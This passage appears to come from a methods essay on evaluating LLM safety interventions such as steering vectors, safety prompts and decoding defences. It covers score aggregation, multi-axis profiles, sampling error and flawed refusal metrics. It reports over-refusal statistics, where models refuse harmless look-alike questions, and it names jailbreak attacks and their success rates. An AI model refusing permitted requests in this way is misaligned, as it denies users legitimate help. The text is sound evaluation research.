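A single score also depends on which answers go into the average. Becker and colleagues propose PCS, which sets the steering strength for each prompt according to how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering vector. They report steering scores of 1.150 and 1.151 on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, compared with 0.606 and 0.624 for RePS, which learns its edit from preferences. On the AxBench scale, these scores would put PCS above the average for prompting.

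Becker and colleagues write that they focus on "steerable" examples to measure the "maximum achievable alignment". These are prompts on which steering shifts the model's preference between two answers by more than 0.2. If the scores come only from such prompts, they don't show how well the method works on prompts in general.

Becker and colleagues write that about 77% of their results show a pronounced shift. If the reported average of 1.15 covers only those results and the other 23% scored zero, the average over all prompts would be 0.89. That is still well above RePS's 0.606, and the lead would disappear only if fewer than 53% of prompts responded. Selection alone may therefore not explain the gap. But the comparison is fair only if the other methods were tested on the same prompts with the same selection, and the paper's appendix describes a judge that rates coherence from 1 to 5, which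 does not allow a score of zero. The small error margins, 0.01 and 0.02, don't rule out a bias in the choice of prompts, since repeating an evaluation would not remove it.

For a safety method, the prompts on which it doesn't work may matter most. A refusal vector that works perfectly on 77% of harmful requests still leaves 23% for an attacker to find. Reporting the share of prompts on which a method works, along with its average effect over all prompts, would let readers see how often it fails.

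Choosing the steering strength can inflate a score in a similar way. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) gives each concept its highest combined score over all the strengths tried. Suppose the strength made no difference, and each answer had a one-in-five chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0. The true average would be 0.20, but with five answers at each of 14 strengths, the best strength would still average about 0.53 by luck. Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the strength on one half of the instructions and scoring it on the other.

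### Publishing and varying the weights

AxBench gives its three ratings equal weight, which is a value judgement. Suppose one answer is rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, another is rated 2 for the concept and 1 for the instruction, and both get 2 for fluency. Both score 1.5. If the concept counts double, the first scores 1.33 and the second 1.6. If the instruction counts double, the scores are reversed. A company that wants its product mentioned and a teacher who wants questions answered could reasonably rank the same two methods differently.

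Defenders of a single score can reply that this is a reason to publish the weights, so that readers can substitute their own and see whether the ranking changes. Someone who reads a table of ten columns also applies weights, but never writes them down. Yang and colleagues take a step toward disclosure by stating that their main finding holds "under our default aggregation". Becker and colleagues tune their method with a weighted mean of three quantities, but the table of settings in their appendix does not list the weights.

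The reply works for quantities measured on the same answers, but less well for harm that appears on other prompts. Suppose a method averages 1.5 for concept, 1.8 for instruction and 1.9 for fluency, and an evaluator adds a safety rating, which is 2 if the model resists every jailbreak. The harmonic mean of the four averages is 1.78. If a fifth of the jailbreaks succeed, the safety rating drops to 1.6 and the combined score to 1.69. Raising the concept rating from 1.5 to 1.85 would restore the combined score to 1.78. The rule that a zero on any rating makes the combined score zero protects against this trade within a single answer, but not when the averages come from different prompts.

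If safety had a larger weight, a method would need larger gains elsewhere to offset a loss of safety, but large enough gains would still offset it. An operator who finds this trade unacceptable could set a maximum attack success rate, reject every method above it and rank the rest by the combined score. To do that, the operator needs the attack success rate as a separate number.

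## The view that an intervention needs a profile on several axes

A profile reports each measure separately, such as refusals, biased answers and waiting time, and whoever uses the method decides how much each one matters. The main reason to separate them is that a good result can have more than one cause. A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may refuse more of everything. Its refusal rate on harmful requests could be the same either way, so the evaluator needs a second measure to tell which happened.

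*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* sets out this view most fully. The preprint argues that interventions act in such different places that no single benchmark or family of metrics can cover them. Broad tests of trustworthiness such as TrustGPT and TrustEval were not designed to isolate what a runtime control adds, such as delay. The preprint therefore crosses its four dimensions (safety, privacy, fairness and truthfulness) with five axes and suggests metrics for each of the twenty combinations.

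### The five axes

Effectiveness is about how reliably a mechanism M produces the intended behaviour, and under what conditions it fails. If x is a prompt from the target distribution D, and Y_M(x) is the output with the mechanism on, then

Effectiveness(M) = E over x in D of [ 1{Y_M(x) is desired} − 1{Y_M(x) is undesired} ]

E stands for the average, and 1{·} is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of desired outputs minus the share of undesired ones. An answer like "I have no comment" can count as neither, in which case it contributes 0 to the average. The usual metric for safety is the attack success rate, and for privacy it is the share of attempts that extract memorised text.

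This formula doesn't subtract the baseline, so a mechanism that does nothing can still score high. Llama 2 7B already refuses 98.5% of the HarmBench sample. If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as undesired, such a mechanism has an effectiveness of 0.97 on this model.

Locality, the preprint's name for specificity, is about whether the effects stay within the targeted behaviour. Its formula does subtract the baseline:

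ΔU(M) = E over x in D_benign of [ u(Y_M(x)) − u(Y(x)) ]

Here Y(x) is the output without the mechanism, D_benign is ordinary harmless traffic, and u is any measure of usefulness, such as accuracy or a judge's rating. The over-refusal rate is a common metric. If u is 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal, the Llama 2 safety prompt gives Mistral-7B a ΔU of −0.14 on XSTest's harmless questions.

Generality is about whether the effect survives a change of task, domain, language or attacker. The evaluator scores the mechanism on K test distributions, calls the results s_1 to s_K, and reports both the average and the minimum:

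s_avg(M) = (1/K) Σ_k s_k(M)  and  s_min(M) = min over k of s_k(M)

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests in English, 90% in French and 40% in Zulu. The average is 75%, but an attacker who can use a translation tool will choose Zulu, so the worst case of 40% is the better guide to security. The average is a better guide to ordinary use if each language is weighted by its share of traffic. For fairness, the equivalent of the worst case is the score of the worst-off demographic group.

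The worst case needs careful interpretation because it covers only the tested conditions. Adding another test can lower s_min but never raise it, so a paper that tests more conditions may look worse than one that tests fewer. Chance also lowers the minimum. If a filter truly blocks 90% of requests in each of five languages, and the evaluator tests 100 prompts per language, the lowest of the five measured scores will average about 86.5%.

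Interpretability is about whether an auditor can see what the mechanism did and why. The preprint writes

T(M) = E over x in D of v( a_M(x), τ_M(x), z_M(x) )

where a is the action taken, such as a refusal or a redaction, τ is the set of policies, detectors or thresholds that triggered it, and z is the record left behind, such as a log entry. The function v is supposed to turn these into a score, but the preprint doesn't define it. The most concrete metric on offer is provenance completeness, which checks whether the record of each intervention names the stage, the policy, the risk score and the threshold.

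Efficiency is about the extra time, memory, computation or tokens:

ΔC(M) = E over x in D of [ C_M(x) − C_base(x) ]

where C is the cost of answering a prompt. A common metric divides the response time with the defence by the time without it and averages this ratio over the prompts. Efficiency hardly depends on the dimension of trustworthiness, since a second pass through the model takes as long for privacy as for safety. In practice the grid has fewer than twenty separate measurements.

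### Three lists compared

Two experimental papers use their own lists. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into general (keeping fluency and unrelated abilities), control (keeping behaviour closely related to the target) and robust (keeping that related behaviour when the inputs change). Si and colleagues group their tests under trustworthiness, utility and robustness, and measure cost separately. The table matches both lists to the five axes.

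| Axis | Goyal and Daumé | Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Efficacy, such as answering harmless requests that look harmful | Trustworthiness: HarmBench, TruthfulQA, BBQ |
| Locality | General specificity: fluency, MMLU, school mathematics. Control specificity: refusing plainly harmful requests | Utility: MT-Bench, Alpaca, MMLU. Over-refusal on XSTest, which they file under robustness |
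| Generality | Robust specificity: refusing harmful requests that carry a jailbreak | Robustness: two automated attacks |
| Interpretability | Not measured | Not measured |
| Efficiency | Not measured | Time, memory and tokens |

The match is loose because the role of a test depends on the purpose of the intervention. For example, refusal of harmful requests is the target behaviour for a safety prompt but the control behaviour for a vector that reduces over-refusal. Si and colleagues also test whether a watermark, a statistical signal that identifies machine-written text, survives the intervention, and this test doesn't clearly fit any of the five axes.

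Goyal and Daumé's control specificity exposes a gap in the preprint's definition of locality, which covers only harmless prompts. That suits interventions that make a model more cautious, but Goyal and Daumé study the opposite case, where the likely side effect is on harmful requests. One of their methods, LinearProbe, steers along the weights of a small classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B it left MMLU accuracy unchanged and slightly raised the mathematics score, but the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.87. An evaluator who tested only harmless prompts would have missed this drop. The remedy is to replace D_benign with every kind of prompt that the intervention is not supposed to affect, including harmful ones.

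Neither experimental list covers privacy. Goyal and Daumé also leave out cost and social bias, and they compare only steering methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Si and colleagues test both whether a model refuses harmful requests (HarmBench) and whether it wrongly refuses safe ones (XSTest), but they have no similar pair of tests for truthfulness. A method that makes a model distrust popular beliefs could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score even if the model also started rejecting popular beliefs that are true. The preprint's grid covers more than either list, but it is only a plan and contains no measurements.

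### Eleven configurations on shared tests

The best source of actual profiles is the study by Si and colleagues, who ran the same tests on methods from three levels. They tested the Llama 2 safety prompt, SAGE, Goal Prioritization and Intention Analysis at the input level, CAA and SEA at the internal level, and DoLa and ROSE at the output level. CAA, SEA and DoLa each appear in two versions, so there are eleven configurations, plus an unmodified baseline.

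They applied all of these to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each configuration has eleven scores, except on Llama 3.1 70B, where they skipped the two attacks because these would have taken too long. They used up to 200 prompts each from HarmBench, XSTest, MT-Bench and Alpaca, and up to 1,000 each from TruthfulQA, BBQ and MMLU. They left out sparse autoencoders, which lacked public code, and methods that repeatedly rewrite a draft, which were too slow.

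The shared tests remove the biggest obstacle to comparing earlier papers. But nearly every method ran at one fixed setting, usually its designers' own. CAA, for example, used a coefficient of 2 at layer 13 on all three smaller models. A weak result may therefore be due to a poor method or a poor setting.

### Dominance between profiles

These are five of the profiles for Mistral-7B, on three of the eleven scores:

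| Method | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Accuracy on BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.675 | 0.090 | 0.867 |
| System prompt | 0.900 | 0.230 | 0.768 |
| Goal Prioritization | 0.990 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| ROSE | 0.825 | 0.120 | 0.677 |
| DoLa-L | 0.705 | 0.050 | 0.867 |

Higher is better in the HarmBench and BBQ columns, and lower is better for XSTest. DoLa-L is the version of DoLa that contrasts the final layer with layers in the lower half of the model.

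One profile dominates another if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. An operator who cares only about these columns has no reason to choose a dominated method, however they weight the columns. DoLa-L dominates Base here because it refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, with the same accuracy on BBQ.

In the other nine pairs, each method beats the other on at least one measure. The system prompt scores better than ROSE on HarmBench and BBQ but leads to nearly twice as many refusals of harmless questions. Goal Prioritization has the best HarmBench score and the worst scores in the other two columns. Four of the five methods are therefore on the frontier, the set of methods that no other method dominates.

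The four interventions can still be ranked by how many harmless requests they refuse. With 200 prompts in each refusal test, moving from DoLa-L to ROSE adds 24 refusals of harmful requests and 14 of harmless ones. Moving from ROSE to the system prompt adds 15 and 22, and moving from there to Goal Prioritization adds 18 and 30. For each extra harmful request refused, the number of extra harmless requests refused rises from about 0.6 in the first step to 1.5 in the second and 1.7 in the third. XSTest's harmless questions were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer of these mistaken refusals.

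The order does not hold on BBQ, where ROSE scores lower than the system prompt. Goal Prioritization scores 0.470 on BBQ, and it also lowers MMLU accuracy from 0.556 to 0.328. Si and colleagues suspect that added prompts disturb the model's understanding of multiple-choice tasks, so part of the loss on BBQ is probably due to confusion about the task rather than prejudice.

Dominance depends on which columns the evaluator includes. Without XSTest, the system prompt would dominate ROSE. With MT-Bench added, DoLa-L would no longer dominate Base, because DoLa-L is rated 8.162 and Base 8.181. That difference is trivial on a ten-point scale, but a lower score on any column rules out strict dominance.

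The more columns a profile has, the less likely it is that one method beats another on all of them. If two methods differ at random on m unrelated columns, the chance that either beats the other on every column is 2 in 2^m, which is one in four with three columns and one in 1,024 with eleven. Real columns are related, so the chance doesn't fall as fast, but a profile that covers everything will still rarely rule out a method. An evaluator can rule out more methods by fixing a tolerance for each column in advance, such as 0.1 on MT-Bench, and ignoring any loss smaller than that.

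### Sampling error

All of this treats the scores as exact, and they aren't. DoLa-L's gain on HarmBench is 0.705 − 0.675 = 0.030, or six prompts out of 200. Another 200 harmful requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and each comes from its own sample of n prompts, the standard error of the difference, its typical random error, is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

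For DoLa-L and Base, the standard error is about 0.046, which is larger than the gain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from −0.06 to 0.12, so the true effect could be a loss.

Si and colleagues report no error bars or significance tests, but this formula gives a rough check. The next table shows each method's difference from Base divided by its standard error, with 200 prompts for the refusal tests and 1,000 for BBQ. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are conventionally significant.

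| Method | HarmBench | XSTest | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 5.7 | 3.9 | −5.8 |
| Goal Prioritization | 9.3 | 7.3 | −20.8 |
| ROSE | 3.5 | 1.0 | −10.4 |
| DoLa-L | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

The large trade-offs are real by this measure. The one case of dominance is not established, since none of DoLa-L's differences from Base is distinguishable from zero. The tie on BBQ is also suspicious, because DoLa-L matches Base to three decimal places on TruthfulQA and MMLU too, which suggests that the decoding change never affected the multiple-choice tests on this model.

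Sampling error also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that no single method improves safety, truthfulness and bias together. On the 70-billion-parameter model, CAA with the sycophancy vector raised HarmBench refusals from 0.880 to 0.975 and improved both TruthfulQA scores. Only BBQ accuracy fell, from 0.948 to 0.946, a difference of two questions in 1,000. On Llama 2 7B, the same method fell short by three questions. Neither result is good evidence of increased bias. A better reason to reject the method is that the larger model's MT-Bench rating fell from 8.95 to 6.40.

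#### Paired tests

The formula above is too pessimistic because it assumes two separate samples, when every method answered the same prompts. Nearly every method refuses the requests that are easy to recognise as harmful, so these add nothing to the difference. A paired analysis uses the difference on each prompt, D_i, which is 1 if only the new method refuses, −1 if only the baseline refuses, and 0 if they agree. The standard error of the mean difference is √(Var(D)/n). Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that papers comparing several models publish these pairwise differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

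McNemar's test serves the same purpose for yes-or-no results. It uses only the prompts on which the two methods disagree. If the intervention makes no difference, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other. Suppose DoLa-L refused six requests that Base answered, and the reverse never happened. The chance of all six going the same way is 2/64, or 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If DoLa-L gained seven refusals and lost one, the net gain would still be six, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.070. With sixteen gained and ten lost, it would be 0.33.

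DoLa-L's gain is therefore significant only if no prompt moved in the opposite direction. The averages that Si and colleagues publish can't show whether any did. Readers could run the test if the paper also gave the number of prompts gained and the number lost for each comparison.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turned the paired test round to ask how many prompts a comparison needs. For a real difference δ, the number is

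N* = ( 2.80 · σ_D / δ )²

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the D_i. The constant 2.80 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the correlation between the answers of DoLa-L and Base is 0.5, detecting a gain of 0.03 takes about 1,860 prompts. With 200 prompts, the smallest gain that the test would reliably detect is about 0.09. A benchmark of this size can evaluate the system prompt but not DoLa-L.

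Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, but 11 of the comparisons still fell short of this standard. One of the 11 had a gap of 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, which was significant by one version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054).

#### Repeated answers and related prompts

Averaging several answers to each prompt also reduces the error, because a model that samples its words at random can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Averaging can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive without any new prompts. It does not reduce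 data noise, so an evaluation with fifty answers to each of ten jailbreaks would still cover only ten jailbreaks.

Related prompts make a sample look larger than it is. Goyal and Daumé combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful questions to make 2,500 test cases. A model that falls for one jailbreak will probably do so on many of the 100 questions, so the cases are not independent. An evaluator can group the cases by jailbreak and account for the correlation within each group when calculating the standard error. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated grouped questions and found that the corrected standard error of a model's average score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the uncorrected one, depending on how strong the grouping was.

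### Many comparisons at once

Measuring several axes also creates more chances for a false positive. Si and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B alone cover eleven configurations and eleven scores, which allows 121 comparisons with the baseline. If no method had any effect, about six of these would still pass a 5% test. Across all four models there are 462 comparisons, of which about 23 would pass.

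Comparing the methods with each other adds more tests, which makes a false difference more likely. In a simulation of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference among the six pairs in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. When the same paper compared six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards.

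Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect, because it sets a stricter threshold. With 121 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0004. ROSE's gain of 0.150 on HarmBench, which is 30 more refusals in 200, has a p-value almost exactly at that limit if one ignores the pairing. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) cites simulations in which such corrections cut the chance of detecting a real difference to below 60% with only ten comparisons.

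A milder option is to control the false discovery rate, the share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position j, that is no greater than 0.05 · j/k. That result and all those before it count as significant. An evaluator who is screening many methods for further study can accept 5% of the discoveries being false. The stricter corrections make more sense for the final decision to release one of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which is closely related to Bonferroni, for confidence intervals on samples of fewer than 100.

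Making fewer comparisons is even better. If an evaluator had chosen HarmBench, XSTest and BBQ in advance as the columns to test for the four interventions in the table, there would be twelve tests and a significance threshold of about 0.004. Eight of the twelve differences meet that threshold even without pairing. The four that fail are ROSE's effect on XSTest and DoLa-L's effects on all three benchmarks. The profile would still include the other columns, as leads for later tests.

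These corrections don't prevent the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant loss as no loss. One of Goyal and Daumé's steering methods lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.07, which they report as not significant, but the true loss could be smaller or larger. To claim that a side effect is absent, an evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable loss, say 0.02, and show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. To claim that one intervention dominates another, an evaluator needs this kind of evidence in every column where the winner is supposed to be no worse.

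### Do the axes overlap?

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* acknowledges that its axes "can overlap in practice", and some of its measures appear under two axes. It lists differences in refusal rate between demographic groups under both effectiveness and locality, and does the same with accuracy on standard benchmarks. It counts calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, towards generality in one place and interpretability in another.

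Counting the benchmarks on which a method wins is misleading when the benchmarks overlap. MT-Bench and Alpaca both use a judge model to rate open-ended answers. On Mistral-7B, nine of the eleven configurations moved the two ratings in the same direction. The exceptions were the two versions of DoLa, which changed the MT-Bench rating by less than 0.02. A win on both benchmarks therefore counts as only one win. An evaluator can drop one of the ratings, or keep both and treat them as repeated measurements of the same thing.

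Two columns can both be necessary even when they respond to the same cause. In the five profiles above, apart from DoLa-L, HarmBench and XSTest refusals rise together because both depend on how readily the model refuses. The rise is good on HarmBench but bad on XSTest, so an evaluator who removed XSTest for being predictable would also remove the evidence of the drawback that came with the safety gain. The overlap between axes is therefore a good argument against adding up their scores, but a weak one against reporting them.

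### Can interpretability be a score?

Interpretability is the weakest of the five axes. The preprint offers three kinds of metric. Provenance metrics check that a record exists. Human agreement metrics measure whether annotators find an explanation correct or helpful, though a convincing explanation can be wrong about why the system acted as it did. The remaining metrics compare probabilities between groups or check the model's confidence, which describes behaviour without explaining it. Judge models are a cheap replacement for annotators, but according to the preprint they are biased by the position and length of an answer and favour their own outputs.

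Provenance completeness is easy to compute, but it suits only some interventions. A filter makes a decision about each message, so its log can record the rule and the threshold. A steering vector that is always on is applied in the same way to every request, so a single line would complete its log. That log would get a full score for record-keeping, but an auditor would still not know why adding the vector made the model refuse.

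Interpretability is worth having because an operator who can't tell which component blocked a message can't fix it. For now, it probably works better as a pass-or-fail requirement than as a score reported alongside accuracy. Neither Goyal and Daumé nor Si and colleagues try to measure interpretability, so no experiment yet shows whether this axis would change a choice between methods.

### How a profile leads to a choice

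The most important objection for an operator is that a profile alone doesn't settle which intervention to use. Four of the five options for Mistral-7B remain on the frontier, and adding axes would probably return the fifth to it. Goyal and Daumé likewise find that no steering method consistently dominates across models, and they suggest that practitioners use the full set of results to pick a method for their own case.

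Si and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing an intervention. The operator first checks what access to the model is available, then chooses one or two target behaviours, then considers the computing budget, and then, if combining methods, favours combinations that have already proved stable. The procedure narrows the options but has no step that checks for an unacceptable side effect.

Limits on the other columns, like the cap on the attack success rate suggested earlier, would supply one. Operators with different limits can use the same table to choose different interventions. Suppose an operator wants the highest refusal rate on HarmBench, with at most 25% refusals on XSTest and at least 0.75 accuracy on BBQ. That operator would choose the system prompt. Another who accepts at most 15% on XSTest, and sets no limit on BBQ because they don't use the model for decisions about people, would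 choose ROSE. Someone running a service for children might require 95% on HarmBench and accept Goal Prioritization's other scores.

A defender of combined scores can fairly answer that these limits are also value judgements, and cruder ones, because they exclude a method at 15.5% on XSTest however good its other scores are. But people outside the field can debate limits. A hospital manager may have a view on how many harmless questions a system can refuse, but is unlikely to have one on the right exponent for fluency.

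Both Si and colleagues and the project page of *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* call for evaluators to run each method at many strengths and publish the resulting frontier. An operator could then choose the setting of ROSE that refuses 15% of harmless questions, rather than being limited to the one setting that was tested. According to the project page, no standard benchmarks trace such a frontier yet.

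Limits also have to allow for sampling error. The system prompt's rate of 23% on XSTest is below the limit of 25%, but its standard error is 3 points, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. Its BBQ accuracy of 0.768 is only 1.3 standard errors above the minimum of 0.75. An operator who needs to be confident that an intervention meets the limits has to test more prompts or require a wider margin.

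## Do the usual scores mean the same for every method?

Testing more prompts makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct a score that measures something other than the intended behaviour. Some scores are based on the model's finished answer, which is searched for refusal phrases or rated by a judge model, for example. Others are based on the probabilities the model gives to text it didn't write, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. An intervention can change one kind of score without changing the other, so the same score may mean different things for different methods.

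In several of Si and colleagues' results, steering left a model unable to write usable answers. The table shows three of these cases, with the baseline score first in each cell, then the score with the intervention.

| Score | SEA for truthfulness, Llama 3.1 70B | SEA for bias, Llama 3.1 8B | CAA against sycophancy, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 0.411 → 0.409 | 0.307 → 0.330 | 0.487 → 0.476 |
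| MMLU | 0.638 → 0.617 | 0.454 → 0.465 | 0.556 → 0.556 |
| HarmBench refusals | 0.880 → 0.000 | 0.905 → 0.070 | 0.675 → 0.790 |
| MT-Bench rating | 8.950 → 1.000 | 7.500 → 1.012 | 8.181 → 1.738 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 319 → about 500 | 339 → 500 | 311 → 500 |

An MT-Bench average of 1.000 means that the judge gave every reply the lowest possible rating. The answers averaged about 500 tokens in all three cases, which is probably the study's limit, so the models seem never to have finished an answer. Si and colleagues report answer length as part of a method's overhead, but it can also reveal collapse without extra measurement. The first three rows of the table show either no sign of collapse or a misleading one.

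### Multiple-choice accuracy

SEA for truthfulness lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score by about two questions in 817 and its MMLU accuracy by 0.021. An evaluator with only a target score and a capability check would conclude that this edit didn't help but did no harm. On the same model, SEA for bias raised MMLU accuracy from 0.638 to 0.722, about four standard errors, but the MT-Bench rating fell to 1.806.

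A multiple-choice score can stay high after a model's output collapses, because the score usually depends only on how the model ranks the options. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and A is correct. A damaging edit then moves 99% of the probability to a meaningless token and divides the remaining 1% among the letters in the same proportions. A still ranks first among the letters, so the answer counts as correct, but the model would almost always write the meaningless token. Si and colleagues do not state how they extracted the MMLU answers, but they probably compared the letters' probabilities, since a model that writes nothing usable could hardly score 61.7% if it had to write its answers.

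Errors also accumulate in longer text. If an edit gives each token a 2% chance of being wrong, a one-token answer has a 98% chance of containing no errors, but a 300-token answer has only a 0.2% chance.

Another possibility is that the edit never touches the token the test scores. CAA left MMLU accuracy exactly at the baseline on three of the four models, with both the refusal vector and the sycophancy vector. If the two vectors had acted on the scored tokens, at least one would probably have changed the accuracy over 1,000 questions.

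Prompt methods can cause the opposite error, in which accuracy falls more than the model's knowledge does. In the study by Si and colleagues, SAGE lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 45.4% to 22.0%. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SAGE, reported almost no loss on Qwen2.5-7B, from 72% to 71%. SAGE's safety check comes before the answer, so the first token may no longer be an answer letter. The probabilities of the letters at that position would then be a poor measure of what the model knows.

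This explanation is supported by five combinations of prompt and model in the study that have an MMLU score of exactly 0.220. These are SAGE and Goal Prioritization on both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama 2 safety prompt on Llama 2 7B. They would all get this score if each ranked the same letter first on every question and that letter was correct 22% of the time. This is an inference, and counting the chosen letters would confirm or refute it. Some of the loss from Goal Prioritization is probably real, since Ding and colleagues also found that it lowered MMLU accuracy, from 72% to 61% on Qwen2.5-7B.

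### Refusal phrases

Si and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of more than 40 phrases. These include "I cannot" and "Sorry", but also "harmful", "illegal" and "malicious". An answer that began "It isn't illegal to open your own car" would therefore count as a refusal, even if the rest of it was helpful. The list in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) includes "never", "is not" and even "Hello!".

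The scoring method also has no category for an answer that neither refuses nor helps. With SEA for bias, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to refuse only 7% of harmful requests on HarmBench, down from 90.5%, and its refusals of harmless questions on XSTest fell from 5% to 1%. But its MT-Bench rating was only 1.012, so it was probably writing unhelpful text that contained no refusal phrase. The refusal rates therefore don't justify concluding that SEA nearly cures over-refusal or that it makes the model dangerous.

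Broken text can also count as refusal. On Mistral-7B, CAA with the sycophancy vector raised the HarmBench refusal rate and lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak attack, from 0.760 to 0.020. But the judge's rating of 1.738 suggests that the answers were mostly unusable. Si and colleagues conclude that internal methods are more robust because they reduce attack success without increasing over-refusal much. However, whenever an internal method reduced attack success by 0.3 or more, its MT-Bench score also fell by at least 2.5 points.

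Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* when they suppressed features related to refusal. Phrase matching detected refusals well, but the absence of a refusal phrase was often not a reliable sign of a successful jailbreak. They switched to the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise whether an answer shows the harmful behaviour in question.

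The error can be large even without steering. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of 330 answers to jailbreak prompts from which its creators had removed all explicit refusals. Human annotators judged only 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. A rule that counts every answer without a refusal as a success would give a success rate of 100% instead of 22%.

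Phrase matching remains common because it is free and always gives the same result. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 answers. It also required answers to have at least ten characters, which would exclude an empty answer but not 500 tokens of nonsense. The paper notes that the list can misjudge answers in both directions, and it reports a judge model's results alongside the list's throughout.

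#### The strange scores of SAGE

SAGE on Mistral-7B has the oddest scores in the study by Si and colleagues. It refused all the harmful requests on HarmBench and all the harmless requests on XSTest that look harmful, but none of the harmful requests disguised by AutoDAN. Its MT-Bench rating was 9.050, compared with a baseline of 8.181, which taken literally would mean the model was otherwise more helpful than before.

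The answer format might explain the XSTest result. SAGE tells the model to look for "potentially harmful content" before it answers. If Mistral-7B includes this check in its response, the word "harmful" in a sentence such as "This request contains no harmful elements" would make a helpful answer count as a refusal. Ding and colleagues used a phrase list without that word, so the same sentence would not have affected their results.

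Si and colleagues do not give this explanation, and some evidence counts against it. Ding and colleagues say that SAGE doesn't require the model to write out its reasoning, although they did not test Mistral. SAGE also shortened Mistral's average MT-Bench answer from 311 to 258 tokens, whereas one would expect an added safety check to lengthen it. Most importantly, the explanation can't account for the AutoDAN result, because a written check that mentioned harm would have counted as a refusal there too, and the attack's success rate would have been close to zero.

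The AutoDAN score may reflect a real failure or another measurement error. Ding and colleagues found that AutoDAN never succeeded against SAGE on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, so a 100% success rate on Mistral would be surprising. Reading twenty answers from each test would probably settle both questions.

Results from Ding and colleagues show that phrase lists and judges can disagree sharply. They tested DeepSeek R1 with the Self-Reminder defence against CodeAttack, which disguises harmful requests as code. The phrase list counted 56% of the attacks as successful, but GPT-4o gave the answers an average harm score of 1.00, the lowest possible. For Gemma 2 without a defence, the phrase list made the opposite error. Under the GPTFuzzer attack, it counted 48% of the answers as refusals, but the answers' average harm score was 4.76 out of 5, so at most 6% of them could have received the lowest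 score.

### Token likelihoods

A likelihood score is the probability a model gives to a fixed piece of text. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) proposed using likelihoods to evaluate steering. They argued that a good evaluation should use open-ended prompts, account for the model's confidence, allow comparison between behaviours and include a baseline.

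Two examples motivated the proposal. Llama 2 7B Chat, steered towards corrigibility with CAA, was asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. It chose to authorise the change when the question came with two options. When asked the same question without the options, it said that it could not change its tone without authorisation.

In the other example, they steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but this doesn't show that the steering failed. The token that led to this answer and the token "immediate" both had a probability of 0.39 to two decimals, so another random seed could have produced the opposite answer.

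For the main test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts per dataset and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing its opposite. They measured the log-likelihood of every continuation with and without steering and rescaled the results for each model. They then averaged the changes over the wanted continuations that were least likely without steering and the unwanted ones that were most likely. This keeps a method from getting credit for preferences the model already had.

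The next table gives the results for the worst half of each set. Positive numbers are good in both columns.

| Intervention | Rise for wanted text | Fall for unwanted text |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, truthfulness | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| CAA, hallucination vector subtracted | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.001 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-term thinking | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| CAA, sycophancy, measured on truthfulness | 0.01 | 0.01 |

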